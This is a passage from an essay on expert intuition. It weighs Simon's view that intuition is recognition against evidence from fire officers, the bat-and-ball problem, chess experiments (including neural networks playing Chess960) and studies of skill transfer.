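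These findings make the networks a poor test of Simon's theory. The networks can choose strong moves very quickly without an explicit search, but part of what they do in that time seems to be a kind of planning. People might do the same, a possibility that Simon's slogan rules out. If a grandmaster's brain rapidly looked ahead without the grandmaster being aware of it, the resulting move would feel exactly like an intuition, and the grandmaster would be no better able to explain it than if it had come from recognition.

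## Are all intuitions recognition, and when can they be trusted?

Simon's claim that intuition is "nothing more" than recognition is true only if no other process produces quick answers that people cannot explain. Chess is a good place to look for recognition, because players meet similar positions thousands of times and soon find out whether they chose well. Psychologists have also studied judgement at fires and in hospitals, where experts often do well, and on laboratory problems, where intuitions are often quick, confident and wrong.

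### The first workable option

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer recounted a difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewers then went back through it looking for decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 in 32 incidents.

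The officers seldom thought they had made a choice, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest an alternative to establish that there had been a choice. At 127 of the decision points, or 81 per cent, the officer treated the situation as an example of a familiar type and did what that type called for. At 18, the officer compared options, but eight of those came from a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for nearly a week and was outside the local firefighters' experience. At the other 11, the officer had to devise something new. Nearly four-fifths of all decisions took less than a minute.

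Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. Klein (1995) describes three levels of the model in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*. At the first level, the commander recognises a typical situation and therefore knows which cues matter, what to aim for, what will happen next and what to do. At the second, something unexpected happens and the commander has to work out a new account of the situation. At the third, the commander tests an action by imagining it step by step, then carries it out, modifies it or moves on to the next action.

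At every level, the commander takes the first option that will work instead of comparing options side by side. Simon had called this satisficing in the 1950s. Klein and colleagues point out that Simon had not explained how people could find a workable option without generating many. In their model, experience makes a plausible option come to mind first.

For example, in one of their cases a semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging on the supports of a sign. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and realized that this would endanger her and his crew. He then considered another standard device, a strap, and rejected it for the same reason. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could go on from behind. This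 took him less than a minute.

The belt was made to fit a firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he should have used a rope. Ropes were no longer a main rescue tool, and he had not thought of one. His experience brought the first two options to mind immediately, but it also kept him from thinking of the best one.

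In another case, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the water's small effect, which don't normally occur together.

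This second case only partly fits Simon's formula. The firefighter noticed that the fire was not behaving like the fires he knew, and that was enough to make him leave, without recognising that it was a basement fire. EPAM can also detect a mismatch between an object and a stored image, so a theory of recognition can accommodate the case if a failure to recognise something can act as a cue.

The interviews are better evidence of what the officers were aware of than of their unconscious thinking. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) believes that experts do not compare options unconsciously either, but an interview cannot establish this. Klein and colleagues also did not formally check whether different coders would classify a decision the same way, and they studied how the officers decided, not whether their decisions were right.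 In the study's favour, the interviewers first looked for deliberate comparison and asked about other strategies only when they could not find it.

### Intuitions that do not come from skill

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted their performance, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

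In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to map their disagreements and found few. Both accept Simon's definition, but only for skilled intuition. They hold that other intuitions come from heuristics, which are general judgement shortcuts that require no experience with the task.

Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. They have replaced a hard question about her grades with an easier one about her reading, and converted the answer into a grade average. Kahneman and Klein call this attribute substitution.

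The guess is too high because early reading predicts later grades only weakly. If both measures are in standard deviations from the average, the best linear prediction is

predicted grade = *r* × reading score

where *r* is the correlation between the two. Suppose that Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average and that *r* is 0.3. The best guess is then 0.6 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 73 per cent of students. The intuitive guess puts her above about 98 per cent.

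Kahneman and Klein stress that a person cannot feel the difference between an intuition of this kind and a skilled one. In both cases a single answer comes to mind, and the person doesn't know where it came from. Confidence is little help in telling them apart, because it often depends on how consistent the available information is, and poor information can be very consistent.

Skill and shortcuts are not always separate, because a shortcut can contribute to a skilled intuition. Klein describes a study by Garcia-Retamero and Dhami in which burglars and police officers judged which houses were worth burgling. Both groups used a shortcut called take-the-best, which means deciding by the most important cue that separates the options and ignoring the rest. The burglars relied on whether there was an alarm, and the police on how easy it was to get in through the ground floor. Novices weighed up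 several cues. Here the experts' skill included a shortcut, and experience affected which cue they used with it. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* similarly treats heuristics as things people learn within a domain. But Julie's case shows that people also use shortcuts where they have no skill.

### The bat and the ball

Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents. Nearly everyone thinks of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

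Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get this wrong, and up to 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones. Carelessness is only part of the explanation. In *The formation and revision of intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants and found that people often kept the wrong answer however they were prompted to think further. Many kept it even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicted it.

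Simon could call this misplaced recognition. People have solved many problems that give a total and the price of one item and ask for the price of the other. If they read "costs a dollar more" as "costs a dollar", the problem looks like one of these, and the familiar response is to subtract. On this account, recognition produces the wrong answer in the same way as a right one, but the cue is misleading. Kahneman and Klein lend this some support when they say that incorrect intuitions "also arise from the operations of memory".

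The explanation can be tested if researchers specify the familiar pattern and the stored response before they look at the results. They can then predict, for example, that people will make the mistake less often if the wording looks less like an ordinary subtraction problem. If every quick answer counts as evidence that the person recognised something, the results can't show that the explanation is wrong.

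Julie's case is harder to explain this way. Hardly anyone remembers a grade average that goes with reading fluently at four. People seem to judge how unusual her reading was and then find an equally unusual grade average. Simon could say that they learned this procedure and retrieve it from memory, but that would again stretch recognition to cover any learned procedure.

Quick, consistent answers that people could not explain would count against Simon's claim if they could not have stored those answers beforehand. An experimenter could invent a scale, such as a rating of cloth from 0 to 400, show people how the ratings are distributed, and ask which rating is as remarkable as a child reading at age four. If people quickly gave similar answers, they could not be retrieving them from memory. If they hesitated or disagreed widely until they had used the scale for some time, Simon's account would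 be more plausible.

*Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children's drawings* offers a possible counterexample of this kind. Kindergartners and first-graders could continue a curve, or pick out its correct continuation, without training or feedback on the task. But the children may already have known some of the patterns, so this is weaker evidence than an invented scale would provide.

One could also defend Simon's claim by defining intuition narrowly. Marewski, Hoffrage and Fisher (2016), in *Modeling and Aiding Intuition*, found no agreed definition in the literature. Klein, for instance, defines intuition as an expression of patterns built up through experience. That definition excludes the estimate of Julie's grade, along with any other potential counterexample to Simon's claim. If every quick, unexplained answer counts as an intuition, it is probably false that only recognition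 produces intuitions.

### Two conditions for trust

Since intuitions feel alike, Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at how the person could have acquired them. They give two conditions for skilled intuition:

1. The environment must have stable regularities, so that some cues really do indicate what is happening or what will happen.
2. The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

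Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions for at least one task. Some can tell that an infant is developing a dangerous infection before blood tests show it. At first they could not say how, but when researchers took them through particular cases, they identified a range of cues. Some of these cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses could learn from the infants' later condition whether they had been right.

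The regularities can be statistical. A good poker player loses many hands but still learns which bets are favourable. Share prices do not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Plenty of practice and seemingly excellent feedback strengthened a worthless intuition.

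In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations:

| Experienced people performed well | Experienced people performed poorly |
|---|---|
| Livestock judges, grain inspectors, soil judges | Stockbrokers |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Test pilots, chess masters | Court judges, intelligence analysts |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors |

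Most of the occupations on the right involve predicting what people will do, often years ahead. An admissions officer may never learn how a rejected applicant would have done.

A formula can use even weak regularities. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, mechanical predictions beat the professionals' judgement in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in eight. Lewis Goldberg found one reason in 1970. He had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests, and worked out from each clinician's answers how much weight they gave each test scale. He then applied those weights to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even though they used only the clinicians' own weights, because they treated identical cases the same way every time.

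The first condition can become circular. Kahneman and Klein infer from experts' consistent failure at long-term political forecasting that the task is impossible. If that failure is the evidence that the environment lacks regularities, the lack of regularities can't independently explain the failure. Successful formulas provide separate evidence that many of the clinical tasks do contain useful regularities, which people don't fully use.

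Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, argues that the evidence for the second condition comes largely from predictive tasks, where people eventually find out who was right. He thinks experts in more theoretical work, such as philosophy, may depend less on direct feedback. This is a fair objection to generalizing from the evidence, but it gives no reason to trust an intuition that nobody has been able to check.

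### Skilled at part of the job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, in which a professional is skilled at some parts of a job but not others, and they think it is the norm. An auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced.

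Recognition helps to explain why professionals do not notice where their expertise ends. A financial analyst sees the same products, managers and accounts when judging a firm as when judging its shares. Because this material is familiar, an impression forms readily in both cases, although experience has trained only the analyst's judgement of the firm. The problem is worse when feedback is quick for short-term judgements but slow or ambiguous for long-term ones, because success at the first kind builds confidence in the second.

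Klein's experts often notice when they are out of their depth, as the firefighter did in the burning house. Kahneman and Klein reconcile this with the analyst's overconfidence by arguing that an expert may be good at noticing an abnormal situation, but people have little ability to tell by introspection which of their intuitions are sound. Engineers and weather forecasters do tend to refuse questions outside their field. They work with standard methods and clear feedback, and their errors have direct consequences, so they have probably learned where their competence ends rather than sensed it.

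### Can simulation teach intuition?

If intuition is recognition, people should be able to acquire it from enough well-chosen examples. The psychologists Martin Seligman and Michael Kahana proposed in *Unpacking Intuition* (2009) that intuition is a kind of recognition memory and that virtual simulation could therefore improve it enormously.

Seligman (2009), in *Much Smarter People*, gives the example of a lieutenant who senses a likely ambush. She has stored the features of many sites and what happened at each, and has learned how much weight to give each feature and combination of features. She judges a new site by its similarity to all the stored sites. This is a broader idea of recognition than Simon's because it includes judging combinations of features she has never seen.

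Seligman cites chicken-sexing as evidence that such judgements can be taught. After many forced choices with feedback, beginners can tell male chicks from female ones very accurately without being able to say how. He thinks simulation could work even better if it concentrated on cases near the boundary between ambush and no ambush, where people are slowest and make the most mistakes.

But a simulator can teach only the regularities that its designers put into it. Seligman expects better investors as well as better surgeons, but if Kahneman and Klein are right about share prices, the investors would learn to predict the simulator rather than the market. Concentrating on close calls can also mislead trainees. A lieutenant who meets an ambush at half of her simulated sites may expect far too many in the field, so her training would also need to show how often ambushes ordinarily occur.

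Direct tests have been modest. In *Training Intuitive Decision Making in a Simulated Real-World Environment*, people watched sequences of objects as if they were moving through a scene, and later made intuitive decisions about related and unrelated sequences. They learned from passive viewing, but articulatory suppression, which interferes with working memory, significantly impaired the training, so even this simple learning was not wholly automatic. The experiment supports the idea that people can acquire intuitions from a simulation, but its task was very different from surgery or command.

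Training with realistic cases may also teach more than recognition. Klein describes a class of Navy pilots who discussed a night flight on which one of them had lost all electrical power just after take-off. They proposed remedies, but often stopped mid-sentence when they realised that the system's wiring ruled out what they were suggesting. The pilots agreed that they had learned more about the electrical system than from memorising a wiring diagram. That is only their own opinion, but they described learning how the system works, which could help them with a failure they had never seen.

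Practice seems to help less with the bat-and-ball problem. In *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem* (Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, 2019), people gave a quick first answer to problems of this type and then a considered one, and most kept making the mistake. *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) used 100 such problems. When people did learn, the improvement was robust and was as likely to come from immediate insight as from careful thought. So quick intuition can produce correct answers to these problems, but practice alone seldom replaces a wrong answer that already comes easily.

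## What happens to expert intuition when familiar conditions change?

If expert intuition depends on stored patterns, it should weaken as a situation departs from those patterns, even within the expert's own field. The expert may recognise fewer cues than usual, or she may recognise all the usual cues when the right response to them has changed, as happens to a cook whose new oven runs hot.

Simon's theory predicts that experts will keep some of their skill after most changes, because many small patterns stay intact, and that the loss should grow with the disruption. A prediction this loose is hard to refute, so the most useful experiments are those in which the researchers estimated beforehand how large the loss should be.

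### Chess positions in a mirror

In their 1996 study of distorted positions, Gobet and Simon showed 25 chess players positions from master games for five seconds each. They left some positions unchanged and reflected others left to right, top to bottom, or both ways. Reflecting a position left to right swaps the king's side and the queen's side, while reflecting it top to bottom swaps White's arrangement with Black's. A reflection preserves every attack and defence, and it doesn't change who is winning unless someone can still castle. A player who stored only the relations between pieces should therefore remember all the versions equally well. No player seemed to notice what kind of change the researchers had made.

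Exchanging the two colours made no reliable difference to recall, but reversing left and right did:

| Group | Pieces correct, left and right as normal | Pieces correct, left and right reversed | Share of recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 19% |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 22% |
| Class A players | 34.5% | 27.5% | 20% |

Chess players usually castle on the king's side. In a database of 10,500 games, White's king was on that side after twenty moves in 82 per cent of games and on the queen's side in 10 per cent. Reversing a position left to right therefore puts most kings and their surrounding pawns on squares where players seldom see them.

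Gobet and Simon point out that masters lost the most percentage points. But all three groups lost about a fifth of what they could normally recall, so masters depended no more on the usual squares than weaker players did. Masters also remembered more of a reversed position than experts did of a normal one.

Before testing people, Gobet and Simon had run a simplified version of CHREST, their simulation of chess memory, on the same task. It stored every pattern with the exact squares of its pieces. Reversal lowered its recall by 11.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.3 for the players. The program had no abstract patterns, yet it kept most of its recall because many small groups of pieces occur on both sides of the board. So specific patterns can account for both what the players still remembered and what they lost. However, the program's figure is an average over nets of very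 different sizes, and the players' figure is an average over different strengths, so the match is less convincing than one at each level of skill would be.

Pertti Saariluoma had moved patterns more drastically, by swapping two quarters of a chessboard. Players remembered the swapped quarters even worse than random positions. But the swap puts white and black pieces in obviously odd places, and players may have concentrated on the rest of the board.

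These are all memory tests, and none required players to find a move. Gobet and Simon acknowledge that a very specific cue may call up a general response, such as attacking the king. A player might therefore remember a reversed position less well and still know what to do in it.

### Outside one's own opening

Most strong chess players specialise in a few openings, the first moves of the game, which lead to characteristic types of position. In 2009, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet tested specialists' recall and problem solving on positions from their own openings and from openings they did not play. On both tasks, the players did better with their own openings by about one standard deviation of chess skill, or 200 Elo points. A grandmaster outside her speciality would thus perform like a master.

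If this loss carried over from problems to whole games, a grandmaster could expect to score only about 24 per cent against an equally strong opponent who knew the opening well. But she would still be about four standard deviations above the average rated player, compared with about five in her usual openings.

Chess960, also known as Fischer random or freestyle chess, prevents players from relying on the openings they know. The pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, the same for both sides, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks. These rules allow 960 arrangements, far too many for players to memorise openings for each.

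*Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* (TarjeiJS) reports that Carlsen came first on the initial freestyle rating list, with 2909. He already led the official classical, rapid and blitz lists. His skill clearly does not consist mainly of memorised openings, but he is one exceptional player, and he may be better than his rivals at search as well as at recognition. A proper test would compare many players' ratings in both forms of chess. It should also measure how much errors increase in the opening moves, because, as with blitz, the ratings could correlate closely even if players generally performed worse. Harder starting positions would probably not explain such an increase. *Quantifying complexity in Chess960* (Colodro, 2026) describes a study in which Marc Barthelemy evaluated all 960 starting positions with chess engines and found the ordinary one statistically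 typical.

With a neural network, researchers can control what the player has experienced. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on about 528 million positions from ordinary games, each labelled with the move that the engine Stockfish preferred. The network, which chooses its moves without search, then played in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, which do search. In ordinary chess it came third of the six, about 105 rating points above its opponents' average. In Chess960 it came fifth, about 130 points below their average. The researchers use these ratings only to rank the players, so the size of the drop is approximate.

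The network's weaker play in Chess960 can't be explained only by the loss of its memorised openings, because Stockfish at full strength had played the first ten moves for both sides. A much smaller network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained reached a rating of 2054 in ordinary blitz but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs.

The result was different when Mészáros and colleagues put their network on the public website Lichess, where it reached a rating of 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. They suggest that people rely heavily on memorised openings and so lose about as much playing strength in Chess960 as the network does, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. The ratings are weak evidence about people because the opponents were not the same in both games. The researchers could not choose who played the network, some opponents were programs,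 and a rating only compares a player with others who play that form of chess.

They also tried artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights. The network's moves were legal 90 per cent of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent in ordinary test positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes a similar decline in language models, which play decently in familiar positions but make worse moves, and more illegal ones, as positions depart from normal play. None of these systems is a model of a human player, but they show that a system trained on examples can lose most of its judgement and still produce an immediate answer that looks normal.

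### When the rules change

In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. According to *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), the experts still played better than the novices. But changes to the deep structure of the game troubled the experts more than the novices, who were more affected by changes in how the game looked. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) mentions one of the structural changes, a new bidding procedure.

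This is roughly what one would expect if experts index their knowledge by the structure of the game. New names for the suits would leave most of that knowledge usable, while a new way of bidding would make much of it wrong. Experts also had more bidding habits that could hinder them, since novices have hardly any.

Bilalić and colleagues object that new rules make a new game, at which a bridge expert is not an expert. This fairly answers the claim that experts are inflexible within their own field. It matters less for Simon's theory, which concerns whether familiar cues still lead to useful responses, even if the game is new. Rules also change in ordinary work. According to *Expertise as mental set*, Marchant and colleagues found in 1991 that expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a tax law they had just read about, which disallowed certain standard business deductions.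 The experts had the new information, but the deductions looked the same as before.

Some evidence of this kind has not held up. In 1995 Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass, supposedly because their work had given them an unhelpful way of seeing it. A better-controlled replication found that people with more experience handling liquids were more accurate.

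### When a familiar answer hides a better one

Experience can keep people from seeing a better solution even when a familiar method still works. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. The next two also had a shorter solution, which more than 80 per cent of people missed. He then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not practised the longer method. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

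The water-jug subjects had only a few minutes of practice and were not experts, so Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in chess players. Their first problem contained a "smothered mate", a famous sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces. This sequence wins in five moves, but a less familiar one wins in three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. In a second experiment, players looked for the best move in five problems, each with a good familiar move and a better unfamiliar one. Every expert solved the easiest of the five, so the table below omits it.

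Weaker players received versions of the remaining problems in which the researchers had moved or replaced a piece or two, so that only the less familiar solution worked:

| Players | Was the familiar solution available? | Found the three-move win | Found the best move, average of four problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Yes | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | Yes | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
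| Masters | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C | No | 0% | 47% |

When the familiar solution was on the board, masters did about as well as Class B players, who were rated some 600 points lower, did without it. Everyone who missed the better solution found it once the researchers removed the familiar one, so they had the necessary knowledge. The groups were small, with only six grandmasters in the first experiment, but a second experiment with different experts gave a similar result.

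All the players who thought aloud noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically seven to ten seconds, so they were not simply less willing to look. Other experts who were shown both solutions badly underestimated the effect, predicting that 74 per cent of masters would find the three-move win.

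The third experiment tests most directly what happens when a familiar cue changes meaning. Twelve specialists in one opening saw a position where a standard plan works, then a position where the plan fails because a bishop stands on a different square. All of them solved both. In a third position, the bishop stayed on that square, but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most players thought of the plan and rejected it. The bishop's position had been a reliable reason to reject the plan before, and may have seemed a particularly strong one because they had just solved the second problem.

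Bilalić and colleagues explain the results with a two-stage model in which recognition supplies a first answer and players then search briefly for a better one. The strongest players did better at both stages. In the second experiment they saw the best move at once in half of the cases, compared with 9 per cent for candidate masters. On the three problems where some players saw the best move at once, the grandmasters and international masters who did not still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

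They conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." That follows for problems like these, where the strongest players had probably seen the better solutions more often than the others had. It is less clear that the same players would do so well with a solution that was new to them too. The third experiment used specialists to reduce this difference in familiarity, but a grandmaster presumably still knows more related positions than a candidate master who plays the same opening.

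A similar effect appears outside chess. Lewandowsky and Kirsner found in 2000 that expert bushfire fighters could reverse their forecast of a fire's path when the same problem appeared in a different context. One senior expert solved the problem that confused the rest.

### Routine and adaptive experts

In the 1980s, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. A routine expert performs familiar tasks quickly and accurately but has little basis for adjusting when the usual procedure stops working. An adaptive expert also understands why the procedure works, and can therefore change it or invent another. If an oven runs hotter than usual, a routine cook keeps ruining the dish until she finds a new cooking time by trial and error. An adaptive cook knows what the heat is supposed to do to the food, so she can work out a shorter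 time after one failure, or beforehand if she knows about the oven.

Next Level Lab's *Adaptive expertise* (2021) gives the example of Malik, who makes metal castings for machine parts and loses his job when manufacturing methods change. Some of his knowledge, such as how to get a smooth finish from a particular kind of mould, may be of little use elsewhere, but knowing how different metals respond to heat could help him with a process he has never used.

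The distinction explains nothing if we call people adaptive only because they adapted. Researchers would have to measure how well people with equal experience understand a procedure before conditions change, and then see whether this understanding predicts who copes. Adaptability may not be a fixed trait. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane uses "cognitive entrenchment" for very stable ways of organising knowledge about a field. He argues that experts can avoid entrenchment because it depends on their task environment and where they direct their attention, as well as on their expertise.

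Simon's theory can account for an adaptive expert, but not by recognition alone. If the cook works out a new cooking time from what she knows about heat, she is reasoning from stored knowledge to an answer she has not stored. She may recognise which knowledge is relevant, but she reaches the answer by search or inference. This fits Simon's view that experts both recognise and analyse, but it means that recognition is only part of their response.

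Why a grandmaster stays skilled in an unfamiliar opening is harder to explain. Small, specific patterns probably account for part of it, as they did in the simulation of reversed boards. Gobet and Waters provide some support for this in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*. They tested a rival theory, which attributes expert memory to the constraints of the domain, by asking 36 players to recall boards randomised in various ways. Skill still helped in a condition where the rival theory implied that it should not.

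Abstract patterns may explain another part. Gobet and Simon accept that masters have general concepts such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, anywhere on the board. They think these are slower to use than specific chunks, because the player has to fit them to the position. Lane and Chang, in *Chess knowledge predicts chess memory even after controlling for chess experience*, found that players who knew more about chess remembered positions better than others with similar experience. They take this as evidence that concepts contribute to memory, although people who learn more concepts from the same experience may also learn more patterns.

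The remaining candidate is search, which works in any position as long as the rules stay the same. To estimate its contribution, researchers could have the same players solve problems from their own openings and from others, with a few seconds per problem in one condition and several minutes in the other. If search makes up for the missing patterns in unfamiliar openings, the gap in performance between the two kinds of problem should be much wider when players have only a few seconds. If the gap stays about the same, search is not compensating, and whatever skill remains in those few seconds must come mostly from smaller or more abstract patterns that the two kinds of opening share.

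## Does expertise in one domain improve judgement in another?

On Simon's account, an executive who leaves a timber company to run a hotel chain should have few good intuitions about hotels, because he has not stored the patterns that experienced hoteliers recognise. He has much less to go on than a grandmaster who leaves her favourite opening but is still playing chess.

Yet some people do well after moving to a new domain, and Eveleth (1999), in *Analogical Reasoning*, raised this as an objection to theories of expertise. Executives brought in from another industry sometimes save failing companies, and some entrepreneurs succeed in one industry after another. If expert performance depends on knowledge of a particular domain, these people are novices in their new industry and should do badly. Eveleth accepts that most expertise is specific to a domain, but he thinks the theory leaves out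 non-experts who perform like experts, and he attributes their success to analogical reasoning.

Simon's theory predicts that experience in one domain gives no advantage in another. If it does give an advantage, something other than the stored patterns of the new domain must be responsible. It could be patterns the two domains share, a general method of solving problems, or an ability the person had before either career. Shared patterns fit easily into Simon's theory, but they explain the advantage only if someone can say in advance what the two domains have in common.

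Success in a new industry may also come from analysis rather than intuition, as when an executive studies the accounts for three months before closing a division. Eveleth's cases count against Simon's account of intuition only if the newcomers' quick judgements were good, but Eveleth names no executives and gives no figures.

### Identical elements

Psychologists use the term "transfer" for the effect that learning one task has on performance in another. Transfer is near if the tasks are similar, as with driving two makes of car, and far if they have little in common, as with Latin and mathematics.

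In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles, telling them the correct answer after each guess. After one or two thousand guesses they had improved a great deal, but nearly all of them improved less on other shapes of the same size. Their skill was uneven even with rectangles. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for rectangles of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 for rectangles of 42. With just ten guesses at each size, chance would produce a few such differences, but Thorndike and Woodworth calculated that it could not plausibly account for all of them.

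In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported training people to estimate the areas of rectangles and then testing them on other shapes. They concluded that practice carries over only where the two tasks share identical elements. For example, someone might judge a triangle by comparing it with a rectangle whose area she has learned, so both tasks use the remembered rectangle. A shared element can also be a habit. The one person who improved as much on the new shapes as on the rectangles had noticed a constant error in the guesses and got used to correcting for it, which works for any shape.

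It was hard to test this theory until psychologists had a way to list the elements of a task. Anderson, Reder and Simon report in *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education* that Mark Singley and John Anderson did this in the 1980s with computer text editors. They broke the skill of using each editor into small procedures, taught people several editors in turn, and found that the number of procedures two editors shared predicted how much time people saved in learning the second. People saved a lot of time even when the editors looked very different, as long as the underlying procedures were the same. If anything, there was slightly more transfer than the theory predicted.

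This is a much stronger result than finding a common element after the event. But text editors are simple enough to analyse completely, and nobody has produced a similar list for running a timber company. The National Academies' *Learning and Transfer* adds that the early work on identical elements neglected the learner, including what she attends to, which principles she extracts and how motivated she is.

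### Chess lessons and music lessons

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of general cognitive ability, and stronger players tend to score higher than weaker ones. Chess might make people more intelligent, or intelligent people might be more likely to take it up and persist. To find out which, researchers teach chess to one group of children and compare them with a group that did not learn it.

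Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the results of many such experiments on chess, music and working-memory training, which is practice at holding and manipulating information in mind. The children took tests of intelligence, memory, mathematics or reading. The figures below give the advantage of the trained children in standard deviations:

| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
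|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | all studies but one | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active control group starts a new activity, such as sports or drama lessons. Children who begin an unfamiliar activity may try harder on the tests because the novelty excites them or because they expect to improve. A passive group doesn't get this boost, so comparing it with children learning chess or music makes the boost look like an effect of the training. An active group does get it, so any remaining difference is better evidence of what the training itself did, and for music and working memory hardly any difference remains.

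Working-memory training improved children's performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations relative to active controls, but the benefit did not extend to mathematics or reasoning. The evidence that skills don't transfer is weaker for chess than for music, because only one chess study had an active control group.

Sala and Gobet take the lack of far transfer as substantial support for the theories of chunks and templates, which predict it because knowing patterns of chess pieces doesn't help in an arithmetic test. But any theory that treats expertise as specific to a domain predicts the same, including the Dreyfus brothers' theory, which rejects chunks. The experiments also differ from Eveleth's cases because they tested whether lessons make children who are beginners better at schoolwork and general reasoning. An executive with thirty years of experience has far more knowledge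 to transfer, and a new industry is probably closer to his old one than algebra is to chess.

Sala and Gobet's result for music is disputed. In 2020 they published a larger analysis, with 54 studies and nearly 7,000 children, and again found a small overall advantage (0.18) that almost vanished against active controls (0.06). Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and objected that some of the comparisons were unfair. In 21 of the 110 comparisons with active groups, the control children had practised almost exactly what the test measured. Some, for example, were trained in the sounds of speech and then tested on them. If the music group does as well as these children, that is little evidence that music has no effect.

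Bigand and Tillmann removed those 21 comparisons, along with studies that had not tested the children before the lessons and a few outlying results. The overall advantage of music rose to 0.23, which would put the average music pupil ahead of about 59 per cent of the control children. They also questioned the finding that music has no effect when researchers assign children to groups at random. Sala and Gobet had based this finding on an analysis that left out five outlying results, but their program had flagged nine. With all nine removed, random assignment made no significant difference to the effect of music.

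The objection about unfair comparisons is a good one, but the figure of 0.23 doesn't settle the matter, because it combines studies with active and passive control groups. Bigand and Tillmann report that the type of control group had no significant effect, but this doesn't show that it had none, and only the active groups rule out excitement and expectation as explanations. Two other recent analyses that they cite, by Cooper and by Román-Caballero and colleagues, found similar overall advantages of 0.28 and 0.26. Music may well have a small effect on other abilities, but an effect of this size would not explain how an outsider could judge an industry as well as its veterans do.

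### Scientists outside their field

A more direct test of the objection is to give experienced people a problem from another field. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, describe two such studies before reporting their own.

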